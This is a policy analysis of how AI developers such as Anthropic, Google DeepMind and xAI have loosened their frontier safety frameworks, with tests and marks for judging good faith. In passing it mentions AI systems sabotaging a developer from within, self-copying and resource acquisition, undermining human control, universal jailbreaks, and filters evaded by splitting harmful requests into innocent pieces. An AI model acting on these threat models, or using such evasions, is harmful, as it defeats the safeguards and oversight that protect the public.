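# Tests for whether an AI developer's loosening of a safety commitment is made in good faith

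## What would make a loosened safety commitment a good-faith revision?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test those models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what they will do if they find any. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

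Developers often revise these documents, and many revisions require less of the developer than the earlier text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier pause commitments. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. The finding does not explain why the companies made these changes. A developer may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was too strict, or because the rule has become inconvenient.

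### What a framework commits a developer to

Pistillo (2025) describes two main components of frameworks in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*. The developer first names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. It then says which safeguards it will apply when a model reaches a threshold, and that it will hold back if those safeguards fall short. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls this an if-then commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model.

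An invented company, Alder, might write:

> If any model we build, for customers or for our own staff, breaks into a well-defended test network in 10 of 100 attempts, we will keep it out of use until its filters stop 99 of 100 requests for help with such break-ins. An outside team will check the filters before anyone uses the model.

The threshold here is 10 successes in 100, and the filters are the safeguard. If Alder cannot build good enough filters in time, it must delay the model, and that possible delay gives the commitment its force. The test measures the real danger only indirectly. Karnofsky notes that developers generally test on tasks easier than the one they fear, and that a commitment can include a buffer, so that protections start when a model comes near the dangerous level. The test can overstate or understate the danger, which is one reason an honest developer might later want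 to change the threshold.

A developer normally decides for itself whether to loosen a commitment. As of December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and its board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board with a role in the company's governance. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviewed proposals and made a recommendation. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviewed them. METR quotes all three procedures, and none gave a regulator or an outside reviewer a veto. But California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that rewrites its framework also changes part of what the law requires of it.

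### Five ways to loosen a commitment

Loosening means any change that lets the developer do something the old text forbade, or skip something it required. Alder could loosen its commitment in five ways.

| Form of loosening | Change to Alder's text | What Alder can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | "10 of 100 attempts" becomes "30 of 100" | Release a model that succeeds 20 times, with no filters at all |
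| Weaken the safeguard | "99 of 100 requests" becomes "90 of 100" | Release a model whose filters miss ten times as many requests |
| Narrow the scope | "any model we build" becomes "any model we sell" | Let its own staff use a dangerous model unfiltered |
| Turn "will" into "may" | "we will keep it out of use" becomes "we may" | Decide case by case |
| Drop a procedure | The last sentence disappears | Check its own filters |

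Real revisions are seldom this easy to interpret. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces individual commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but the later text mentions only "historical rates". This gave DeepMind more room to decide what counts as crossing the threshold, though it did not raise the threshold by any stated amount. OpenAI added a footnote under which adapted or compressed versions of a model below its High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. In another revision, a commitment that the developer "will" update its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) was changed so that the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". In August 2025, xAI replaced its commitment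 to have outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them.

Of the 306 changed commitments that Zhu could follow from an older text into a newer one, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The count leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, so those 230 make up less than three quarters of all changes. It also weights trivial and vital commitments equally. Language models did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently of Zhu, although two other models that coded a sample also found mostly weakening.

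Some changes loosen a commitment in one way and tighten it in another. Alder might raise its threshold to 30 while requiring filters that stop 999 of 1,000 requests. That would look like a loosening to someone worried about moderately capable models and a tightening to someone worried about the most capable ones. Zhu found 54 such changes and recorded them as weakenings by rule; without them, the share falls to 70%. Revisions of whole documents can be mixed too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's pause commitment and introduced regular published risk assessments.

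### Why the new text cannot settle the matter

Suppose Alder raises the number in its commitment from 10 to 30. The revised commitment would read the same whether the change was a recalibration or backsliding. It is a recalibration if Alder's engineers have discovered that the test network contained an old flaw that real companies patched years ago, and models that succeed 20 times on the test fail against every properly maintained network. In that case, the old number was too low for the risk, and Alder is correcting it. The change is backsliding if Alder is loosening the commitment because it has become inconvenient to keep, for example because its newest model has just scored 22, the filters are months from ready, and a rival launches in three weeks.

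Both can also be true. Few people look hard at a threshold until a model comes near it, so the score of 22 may have prompted the engineers to look for a flaw. Late timing is therefore suspicious but far from conclusive, because the months before a model crosses a threshold are also when a developer learns most about whether the threshold makes sense. It would be more revealing to know whether Alder searched equally hard for flaws that made the test too difficult and so hid a danger.

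Observers therefore have to look at how and why a developer made a change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that without a changelog listing a developer's changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Zhu treats a developer's silence about a change as evidence of what the public could see, and draws no conclusion from it about motive.

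### Good faith and merit

A revision's good faith depends on motive, and is easily confused with its merit, which depends on whether the new rule deals with the danger better than the old one did. Alder recalibrates in good faith if the people who decided on the change believed the old rule was wrong for the risk, and would have changed it even if keeping it had put them at no disadvantage.

Whether Alder revises its commitment in good faith is separate from whether the revision is right. Its engineers might sincerely but mistakenly believe that the test network was flawed, and their honest revision would then allow a dangerous model to be released. Or its executives might raise the number purely to meet a launch date, when the old number happened to be too low anyway. Reactions to Anthropic's version 3.0 show people judging the two separately. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*,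 came to view the revision more favourably because they thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company will not follow. They also acknowledged that the revision had caused some people to lose trust in Anthropic's commitments.

Motive matters even when the new rule is better, because critics usually don't have the trial results they would need to judge Alder's revision on its merits alone. Motive also helps outsiders predict what Alder will do later. They read a framework partly as a forecast of how the developer will behave when a model turns out to be dangerous. A company that moved one number to meet a launch date may well move another, so its remaining commitments deserve less weight even if 30 was the better number.

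Outsiders cannot observe motives directly, and the many people in a company have different motives. Outsiders can sometimes observe conduct, so the tests below use it as evidence of motive.

### Five tests and where they come from

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 when METR was called ARC Evals, lists what a good policy should cover. Under accountability, it asks how a developer ensures that third parties have opportunities to criticise the policy and that changes to it do not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". The post sets no notice period and does not define opacity, but an outsider could still check whether people had time to object before a change took effect, and whether readers can see what changed and why.

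The five tests come from METR's post, provisions in developers' own frameworks, duties that public authorities have since introduced, and Zhu's measurements. No single source contains all five.

1. New evidence: the developer points to something it has learned since it wrote the old rule. Magic, a company that builds coding models, wrote in its framework that it might raise its threshold because public evidence may emerge that more capable models are safe to spread.
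2. Published reasons: the developer discloses every change and explains it. This answers METR's worry about opacity. California now requires a published justification for material changes, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a changelog that covers how and why the framework changed.
3. Independent review: someone without a stake in the result examines the change, preferably before it takes effect. METR asked for third-party critique, and Magic promised input from outside security and AI safety advisers.
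4. Equal willingness to tighten: what the developer learns leads it to stricter rules as well as looser ones. Microsoft's framework allows for both, since advances in the science may add requirements or remove the need for them. Zhu's counts show which way changes have actually gone. Neither source proposes this as a test of motive, so the test is an inference from their material.
5. A higher burden of proof for loosening: a looser rule needs a stronger case than a stricter one. Magic required board approval, as well as the outside advice, before it raised its threshold. METR came near the same idea in its conditions for continuing despite unsafe conditions, described below.

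METR's conditions concern competition, which does not fit easily with the definition of good faith given above. A developer that loosens a rule because rivals are moving ahead has not discovered that the rule was wrong for the risk. METR nonetheless accepted in 2023 that a developer might in some scenarios continue past its own limits, if it believed the risks from other companies' progress were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using this exception and that its work was no longer safe. By that standard, a developer can honestly loosen a rule because of competition, but only if it admits that the danger remains. A developer that responds to a rival but describes the change as a technical correction is not being candid, even if the new rule has merit.

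The tests help distinguish good faith from bad because a company revising honestly can usually pass them with little effort. If Alder really found a flaw in its test network, it already has the results and can easily publish a summary. A company that changed the number to meet a launch date has to invent a reason or stay silent. The tests can still mislead in both directions. Alder might have to withhold details that would help attackers, and a cynical company can commission a report to justify its change. Passing all five tests therefore makes good faith more likely but doesn't prove it. The tests for evidence and for burden of proof also concern the merit of the revision as much as the company's motive.

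### Four marks for real cases

Each test gets one of four marks when applied to a particular revision:

- Met: the public record shows that the developer did what the test asks.
- Partly met: the developer did some of it, or did it for some of the changes only.
- Not met: the record shows that the developer did not do it, or the test calls for a public act and there is no trace of one.
- Cannot be told: the answer depends on facts that only the developer holds, or the record is too short to show a pattern.

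The last two marks need care because silence does not always mean the same thing. Suppose Alder moves its threshold from 10 to 30, posts a redline (the new text with every edit marked), and explains each edit. It says that a new trial exposed a flaw in the test network but gives no figures. Alder then meets the mark for published reasons and partly meets the one for new evidence. If it says nothing about reviewers, readers cannot tell whether the change was independently reviewed, since a company can commission a review without announcing it. If it says that only its own staff looked at the change, it does not meet the mark for independent review. A first revision cannot show whether Alder tightens as readily as it loosens. Alder does not meet the burden of proof if its published procedure requires no more for a loosening than for a tightening and it offers no stronger case for this one.

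## Does the developer cite new evidence for the change?

A developer passes this test if it cites something it has learned since adopting the old text, and if that knowledge would have justified a different rule at the time. The wording follows an exception in US water law that lets regulators relax a pollution permit because of new information. Alder's discovery about its test network meets both conditions, since the company would have chosen a higher threshold if it had known about the flaw. News that a rival will launch in three weeks meets only the first, because a model that breaks into networks would have been just as dangerous if Alder had foreseen the launch when it wrote the threshold.

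Anthropic accepted a standard of this kind in version 1.0 of its framework, where it promised a formal process for changing its safety levels "in response to new information" (Anthropic, 2023). It did not say what sort of information would justify a change.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence that the risk is lower than the developer thought supports recalibration most directly. Alder's outdated test network is one example. Anthropic gave two more in 2023, when it said that a model might no longer need such strong safeguards if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere.

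A developer may also learn that a safeguard does not work. Suppose Alder's filters meet their target of stopping 99 of 100 harmful requests in the laboratory, but attackers get past them by splitting each request into innocent-looking pieces. The target is then the wrong one, and Alder has good reason to change it. But the danger remains, so the change is a recalibration only if Alder adopts a safeguard it expects to work better.

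Cost is harder to classify. If the filters double the price of running the model, that explains why Alder wants to drop them, but the danger is unchanged. Someone could reply that safeguards always involve a trade-off, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) states that the company weighed risks and benefits when it set its standards. A developer that openly weighed costs and later found that it had underestimated them tenfold might honestly conclude that it had struck the wrong balance. Outsiders could credit this only if the developer published both the old and new estimates. Otherwise, a developer could use the same argument to drop any commitment that proved hard to keep, even though commitments matter mainly when they are hard to keep.

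The behaviour of rivals is the weakest ground for calling a change a recalibration. If a competitor already offers an equally dangerous model without filters, attackers will use that one, so Alder's filters prevent less harm than they used to. But Alder's own model is no safer than before, and every developer can make the same argument by pointing at the others. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote in 2023 that other companies' models should not count as a reason to lower a safety level. It later added a competitor clause, and its case for version 3.0 relied partly on the claim, which Williams and Freund summarise, that some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers adopt them too.

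### Why timing matters

Late evidence is suspicious but far from conclusive, and some invented numbers show how much its timing should count.

When no model is near a threshold, an honest company might have a 10% chance of finding and announcing a flaw in one of its thresholds, because few people are looking. A cynical company might have a 1% chance of announcing one, because it has nothing to gain. An announcement is then ten times as likely to come from the honest company. When a model nears the threshold, the honest company looks harder, and its chance might rise to 40%. But the cynical company now needs an excuse, so its chance might rise to 80%, making the same announcement twice as likely to come from the cynical company.

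A developer can make late evidence more convincing by showing that its need for the evidence did not influence the results. It might publish results obtained before the pressure began, or results from people who gain nothing from the release. It can also say in advance what would change its mind. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework did some of this. If a model triggered an evaluation before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate whether the evaluation had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write new evaluations and update the framework before resuming training. Pausing first protects the public during the investigation, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to find fault with the evaluation.

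### October 2024: testing every six months instead of three

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements made after training. Version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

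Anthropic disclosed on its page of framework updates that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, the techniques that draw out everything a model can do. Anthropic wrote that it was extending the interval to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Its changelog also said that the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

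Anthropic could not have had this experience in September 2023, so the evidence is new. It is relevant to whether the safeguard works, because a hurried test can miss an ability that a slower one would find, so testing more often may detect less. Anthropic also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. These admissions embarrassed the company, which makes them more believable than a general remark about lessons learned.

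The evidence gives weaker support for choosing six months in particular. Part of the problem was cost, since a larger team might have tested thoroughly every three months. Anthropic published no comparison between rushed and unhurried tests, and a three-day overrun does not obviously call for three extra months. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside review of version 2.0, suggested a narrower cause. The old rule seemed to require each round of tests to finish within three months of the previous round, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take. A deadline for starting the tests would have solved that without doubling the interval. The rule was unclear in other ways too. A reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* had already asked whether the three-month condition applied during training.

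The timing counts only mildly against Anthropic. It had just missed the deadline, but it was not trying to release a model that the old interval would have blocked. In reply to the outside review, an Anthropic employee said that the tests had significantly under-elicited the models' abilities, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that they were unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation. The reviewer thought six months was "fine for now" but expected it to become too long as models grew more dangerous and progress sped up. Version 1.0 had already suggested that higher safety levels might need tests at every doubling of effective compute.

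Anthropic gave a similar reason again in July 2026. Version 3.4 allowed its Risk Reports, the recurring risk assessments introduced in version 3.0, to describe the situation as of a date before publication. The stated aim was to avoid "rushed analysis" of recent changes. Deadlines may damage such work, but the company may also have found a reason that is easy to reuse. A published comparison of test results would help outsiders judge.

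### May 2025: fewer insiders to guard against

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to protect against theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without Anthropic's filters.

In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, it promises controls against "basic insider risk" and excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state has recruited them. A sophisticated insider here is anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. This includes a junior engineer who may ask for an hour on such a system.

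Anthropic announced on May 22, eight days after the change, that it was applying its ASL-3 standards, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under them. The next day, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. "Quietly" is only partly fair, because although Anthropic called the revision minor, it listed it publicly and explained it in the changelog.

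Anthropic's explanation relies on two accounts of how harm might happen. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the filters, was more likely than theft to give them this access, and that the few employees capable of theft added little risk. For AI that automates AI research, it worried mainly about the system sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft.

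This is an argument that the risk from insiders is low, which is the right sort of argument for a recalibration. But Anthropic did not identify anything it had learned since October 2024, and it cited no security exercise or count of the employees concerned. It could have made the same argument then, because Version 2.0 already had thresholds for helping novices with such weapons and for automating the work of a junior researcher.

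The count matters because Greenblatt suspected that a large share of technical staff might have the relevant access. Greenblatt also noted that criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own engineers may struggle to stop organised criminals, whom the standard still covers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that stolen weights could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that the company's account of weapons risk depends on. Insider theft would still be serious, so the case for the exclusion depends on it being rare.

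The same report offers some support for a more generous view. Anthropic decided to prepare the stronger protections after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before it knew whether its next model would need them. It added more than 100 security controls, and outside auditors suggested important improvements to an early design. People doing that work would have learned a good deal about which attackers mattered. Anthropic also required a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. This hinders the insiders that version 2.2 excludes, so the company kept protections against them even though it stopped promising that those protections would be good enough.

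However, Anthropic did not cite any of this work as a reason for the revision, and might equally have learned from it that it could not meet the old standard in time. Greenblatt suspected this, and thought Anthropic might have been breaking its own rules before May 14, though temporary measures could have kept it compliant. The framework let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim protections that gave the same level of assurance, and Anthropic could have relied on these while it made its case for excluding more insiders.

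A later dispute suggests that the change was more than minor. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* challenged the company's compliance with its security standard, and Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the May 14 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the post's concerns. The author inferred that Anthropic counts employees of its computing suppliers as insiders, and executives at those suppliers as sophisticated insiders. If so, the exclusion covers people outside Anthropic.

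### Can better judgment count as evidence?

One objection is that this test is too strict for rules that began as guesses. In 2023, developers could not run trials on models that did not yet exist, and Anthropic compared setting such rules to "building the airplane while flying it". A developer that now understands the threats better may have no new evidence to cite except its improved judgment.

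Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy previously required ASL-3 safeguards for models that could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. In version 2.0, released in 2024, Anthropic made these abilities a checkpoint that leads to further testing and faster preparation. It explained in the changelog that it had wanted to have some threshold "while we developed a better sense of potential threats", and that it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3.

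A developer can justify a change with new reasoning instead of new evidence. If it finds a mistake in its old argument, it doesn't need an experiment to justify dropping the conclusion. But any developer can say that its judgment has improved, so the claim is credible only if outsiders can examine it. The claim is more credible if the old text marked the rule as provisional, and explaining what was wrong with the earlier thinking helps even more.

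By those standards, Anthropic has a moderate case for changing the self-copying threshold. Version 1.0 described its sample tasks for this ability as placeholders that would change, but Anthropic did not explain in 2024 what it had learned about the threat. The case for the insider exclusion is weaker on the first point. Version 2.0 did not present its insider wording as provisional, and in the same footnote Anthropic committed to strengthening these protections as it prepared for ASL-4. To its credit, Anthropic gave reasoning in 2025 that was specific enough for Greenblatt to dispute point by point. But it never explained why it had thought seven months earlier that most insiders were worth guarding against.

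Developers sometimes present a change as better judgment when it is mostly a matter of convenience. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it trained any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, six weeks before the insider change, on the grounds that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels and that keeping the promise would add "unnecessary complexity". Those may be sensible reasons to reorganise a framework, but they are not evidence that the world needs less warning of ASL-4 dangers. Anthropic did replace the promise with a commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

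### Marks for the two changes

The marks below apply to the longer testing interval and the insider exclusion, and not to the rest of versions 2.0 and 2.2.

| Test | Six-month interval, October 2024 | Insider exclusion, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Partly met: Anthropic cited a year's experience, but no results that point to six months | Not met: Anthropic gave an argument and no finding later than October 2024 |
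| Published reasons | Met: it disclosed the change, the missed deadline and its reason | Met: it disclosed the old and new exclusions and its reason |
| Independent review | Cannot be told: its rules required consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it published no review of this change | Cannot be told: the same |
| Equal willingness to tighten | Cannot be told: this was the first major revision | Cannot be told: three revisions, with changes in both directions, are too few to show a pattern |
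| Higher burden of proof for loosening | Not met: the change needed only the usual approval, and Anthropic did not show that longer gaps were safe | Not met: the change needed only the usual approval, and Anthropic offered no stronger case than for a tightening |

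## Are all the changes and the reasons for them published?

Outsiders cannot weigh a developer's evidence for a change they don't know about. To pass this test, a developer must keep the old text available, list every material change, and give a reason for each.

A developer can leave its old document up, list the changes, or explain the reasons for them without doing the other two. Suppose Alder raises its threshold from 10 to 30 and, in the same revision, changes "we will keep it out of use" to "we may". If it takes the old document down, new readers cannot know that either rule was once stricter. If it leaves the old document up but doesn't list the changes, a careful reader can find both but can only guess at the reasons. If it explains the new threshold at length but doesn't mention the change to "may", it hides the larger change, because no threshold binds a company that can release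 the model anyway.

A change is material if it could affect what the developer does with a model. A spelling correction doesn't need a reason. But the developer usually decides which changes are material, and it can easily present a material one-word edit as stylistic.

### What a redline adds to a changelog

Developers write their own changelogs and can leave changes out. OpenAI's 2025 changelog reportedly omitted one. A redline avoids this problem because software marks the edits between the two versions. Anyone who has both versions can make one, so a developer that keeps its old text online lets outsiders check its changelog.

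A redline is a poor guide to which changes matter, though. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, and METR's side-by-side comparison of the August and November versions shows that the later one added sections for a changelog and for reports on the risks of internal use. It also shows that "assessors" became "evaluators" and that the headings are now numbered. All of these differences look equally important, and the comparison includes no reasons for them. Reorganising a document makes a redline harder to interpret, since a paragraph that has only moved can look like a deletion in one place and an addition in another. Readers therefore need a changelog to learn what the developer was trying to do, as well as a redline to check that no change has been left out.

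### What the law requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires some AI developers to publish the modified text and a justification within 30 days of making a "material modification" to their safety framework. The rule covers developers that train very large models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law does not define "material". It also does not require developers to keep the old version online, list the changes or justify each one separately, so a single paragraph justifying the whole revision might be enough. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

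The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks signatories to explain every update, material or not, in a changelog, and to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, which oversees these models for the EU, within five business days of approving an update.

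The public may see much less than the regulator. Signatories publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A developer could apparently satisfy the code by showing its changelog only to the regulator.

New York's rule resembles California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state's RAISE Act requires large developers to republish their framework with a justification whenever they materially change it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version set them ten times higher, according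 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

None of these rules sets a standard for how good the reason must be. California's legislature said it intended "to create more transparency", and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the phrase. If Alder wrote that it raised its threshold to stay competitive, it would have published a justification.

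Two provisions apply more directly to the change itself. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that invented a technical reason for a change could break that rule, although the attorney general would probably need internal documents or a whistleblower to prove it. The EU code requires frameworks to stay at least state-of-the-art, so the AI Office could object to a revision that fell below that standard, even if the developer explained it well.

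Enforcement of these rules is recent or has yet to begin. California's law has applied since January 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could demand information or order a model's recall starting August 2, 2026. New York's law can't be enforced until January 2027.

California's law also gives developers a reason to weaken their wording. It makes frameworks binding, so a developer that writes "will" takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "may". Some developers might also keep two documents, as Anthropic did when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the legal duty to justify changes covers only the compliance document, a company could loosen its better-known policy without having to publish its reasons.

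### SaferAI's comparison

SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, has done the most detailed outside check on unexplained changes. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

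Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%. The researchers chose a demanding benchmark, so low scores were likely. But a developer that copied the best existing wording on every criterion would have scored 51%, which suggests that the companies could promise much more than they do.

The scores are rough. The paper gives G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, 38% for governance in one place and 42% in another. The scoring also gives a framework credit for containing a commitment, even a bad one, so a developer could score well with thresholds set far too high to catch a dangerous model.

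Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could score the old and new texts in the same way. They found that some revisions made commitments vaguer or weaker "without clear justification". They did not accuse either company of bad faith, writing that some changes might have corrected badly set commitments and that a company might simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practices. They considered this ambiguity especially relevant when a change comes near an important release. They contrasted these revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for which Anthropic published extensive reasoning.

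The study's before-and-after comparisons list only changes that lowered a score, so they do not show whether a revision was weaker overall. They are still good evidence that particular commitments weakened.

### xAI, February to August 2025

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. In place of the promise to let outsiders attack its safeguards, the final version has only a statement that xAI "may" give vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. An outsider who reads a report about a filter learns much less than one who tries to break it.

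xAI also made other promises optional by changing "would" in February to "may" in August. For example, it had committed to notify law enforcement "immediately", but in August it wrote "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores for outside checks on safeguards and test results, for escalating problems, and for sharing information with other bodies. xAI also began requiring outside teams to be "vetted and qualified" instead of just "qualified". This edit is harder to classify because vetting could keep out testers who are unreliable or testers who are inconvenient to xAI.

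The most suspicious change is that the final version dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability, according to the study. This resembles the case of Alder's score of 22, except that xAI removed the limit instead of raising it.

xAI may have had an honest explanation. Companies publish drafts in order to change them, and a model can do well on a test without being able to carry out a real attack. If xAI had concluded that its cyber tests exaggerated the danger, a paragraph and some results would have made the case. But the researchers found no changelog or rationale with the revision, so readers have the sequence of events and nothing to set against it.

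The possibility that xAI's private practice is stronger than its public text doesn't help the company much, because it did less than that text promised when it released Grok 4. The same study reports that xAI released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's test results, although it had committed in its framework to share such results.

### Google DeepMind, February to September 2025

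Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 on September 22, 2025. The earlier discussion of forms of loosening covered two of the changes: the missing "2x" in the threshold for AI research and the safety case that "may" be updated. Stelling and colleagues identified several more.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Draws on four named sources, including misuse incidents and continued testing | Refers to "post-market monitoring" in general |
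| Cyberattack threshold | Two levels, with quantitative benchmarks | One level, defined by added expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Weapons threshold | Mentions scientific protocols and self-replicating agents | Refers to help in "reference scenarios" |
| Who approves safeguards | Three named councils | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Other companies' models | No provision | Their abilities and safeguards can count in judging risk |

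The changes made the thresholds vaguer, but not necessarily looser. A single broad definition of dangerous cyber ability might cover a model that met neither of two precise ones, or it might let the company argue that almost no model qualifies. Google DeepMind knows which effect it intended but didn't say, though one sentence would have been enough.

The provision on other companies' models is easier to interpret. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a misuse threshold can be acceptable to release if its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. That judgment takes into account the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. The company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations". It can also treat its security as adequate if it matches the security of comparable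 models.

The study presents a phrase about using marginal risk "to justify deployment decisions" as a quotation, but those words are not in the framework, which treats rivals' models as one consideration among several. The criticism still holds, because that consideration can help decide whether Google DeepMind releases a dangerous model. For models that speed up AI research, the framework applies the comparison with rivals to security but does not list it as a consideration for deployment safeguards. Google DeepMind also wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every developer adopts them, as Anthropic later argued about some of its own commitments.

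Google DeepMind announced the revision on its website, where Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called it the company's "most comprehensive approach yet" and wrote that they were "expanding our risk domains and refining our risk assessment process". The claim about expanding risk domains is accurate. Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. The framework also covers models that might undermine human control, although the company calls that part illustrative and attaches no criteria for acceptable risk to it. "Refining" may be meant to cover the vaguer thresholds, but readers could not learn from that word that the company had merged two cyber levels into one or removed the names of three councils.

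The framework ends with a section called "Past Updates and Changes", which links to versions 1.0 and 2.0 but does not list any changes. Anyone can easily find the old text and mark up the differences.

### What a comparison finds in version 3.1

Google DeepMind revised the framework again on April 17, 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes two main changes, both of which tighten it. The company introduced tracked capability levels, which trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a full threshold. It also raised the recommended security for models that reach its misuse thresholds, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) announces the tracked levels and explains that they are meant to catch significant risks that appear at lower levels of ability.

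Setting the two texts side by side turns up smaller changes in both directions:

- Version 3.0 listed conditions under which a model's risk is acceptable "if, for example" they hold. Version 3.1 drops "for example", so the conditions look more like requirements.
- An updated model used to need a new risk assessment if its abilities had grown meaningfully. Now the company must also believe that the growth could undermine its case for the model's safety.
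- A new footnote lets the company skip the full capability assessment for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.
- The promise to update the framework at least once a year became a promise to review it.
- Version 3.0 described a level at which a model might undermine human control even while people monitor its output. Version 3.1 has no such level, although it turns the less advanced level into one that requires regular risk assessments.

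The change to assessments of updated models could matter a great deal, since companies often improve a model after its first release. It may also be a sensible way to avoid repeating tests that would produce no new information. A reader who knew only about the two main changes would have no reason to ask about it. Version 3.1 keeps the comparison with rivals' models and still does not name the bodies responsible for approval.

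California's law was in force by then, but whether it required a justification for edits like these depends on the word the legislature left undefined.

### Can readers trust a reason written afterwards?

Under California's 30-day period, a developer can put a revision into effect and publish the justification weeks later, which leaves time to find reasons after making the decision. It would be better to publish the proposed text and the reasons before the change takes effect, so that critics could object while the decision was still open.

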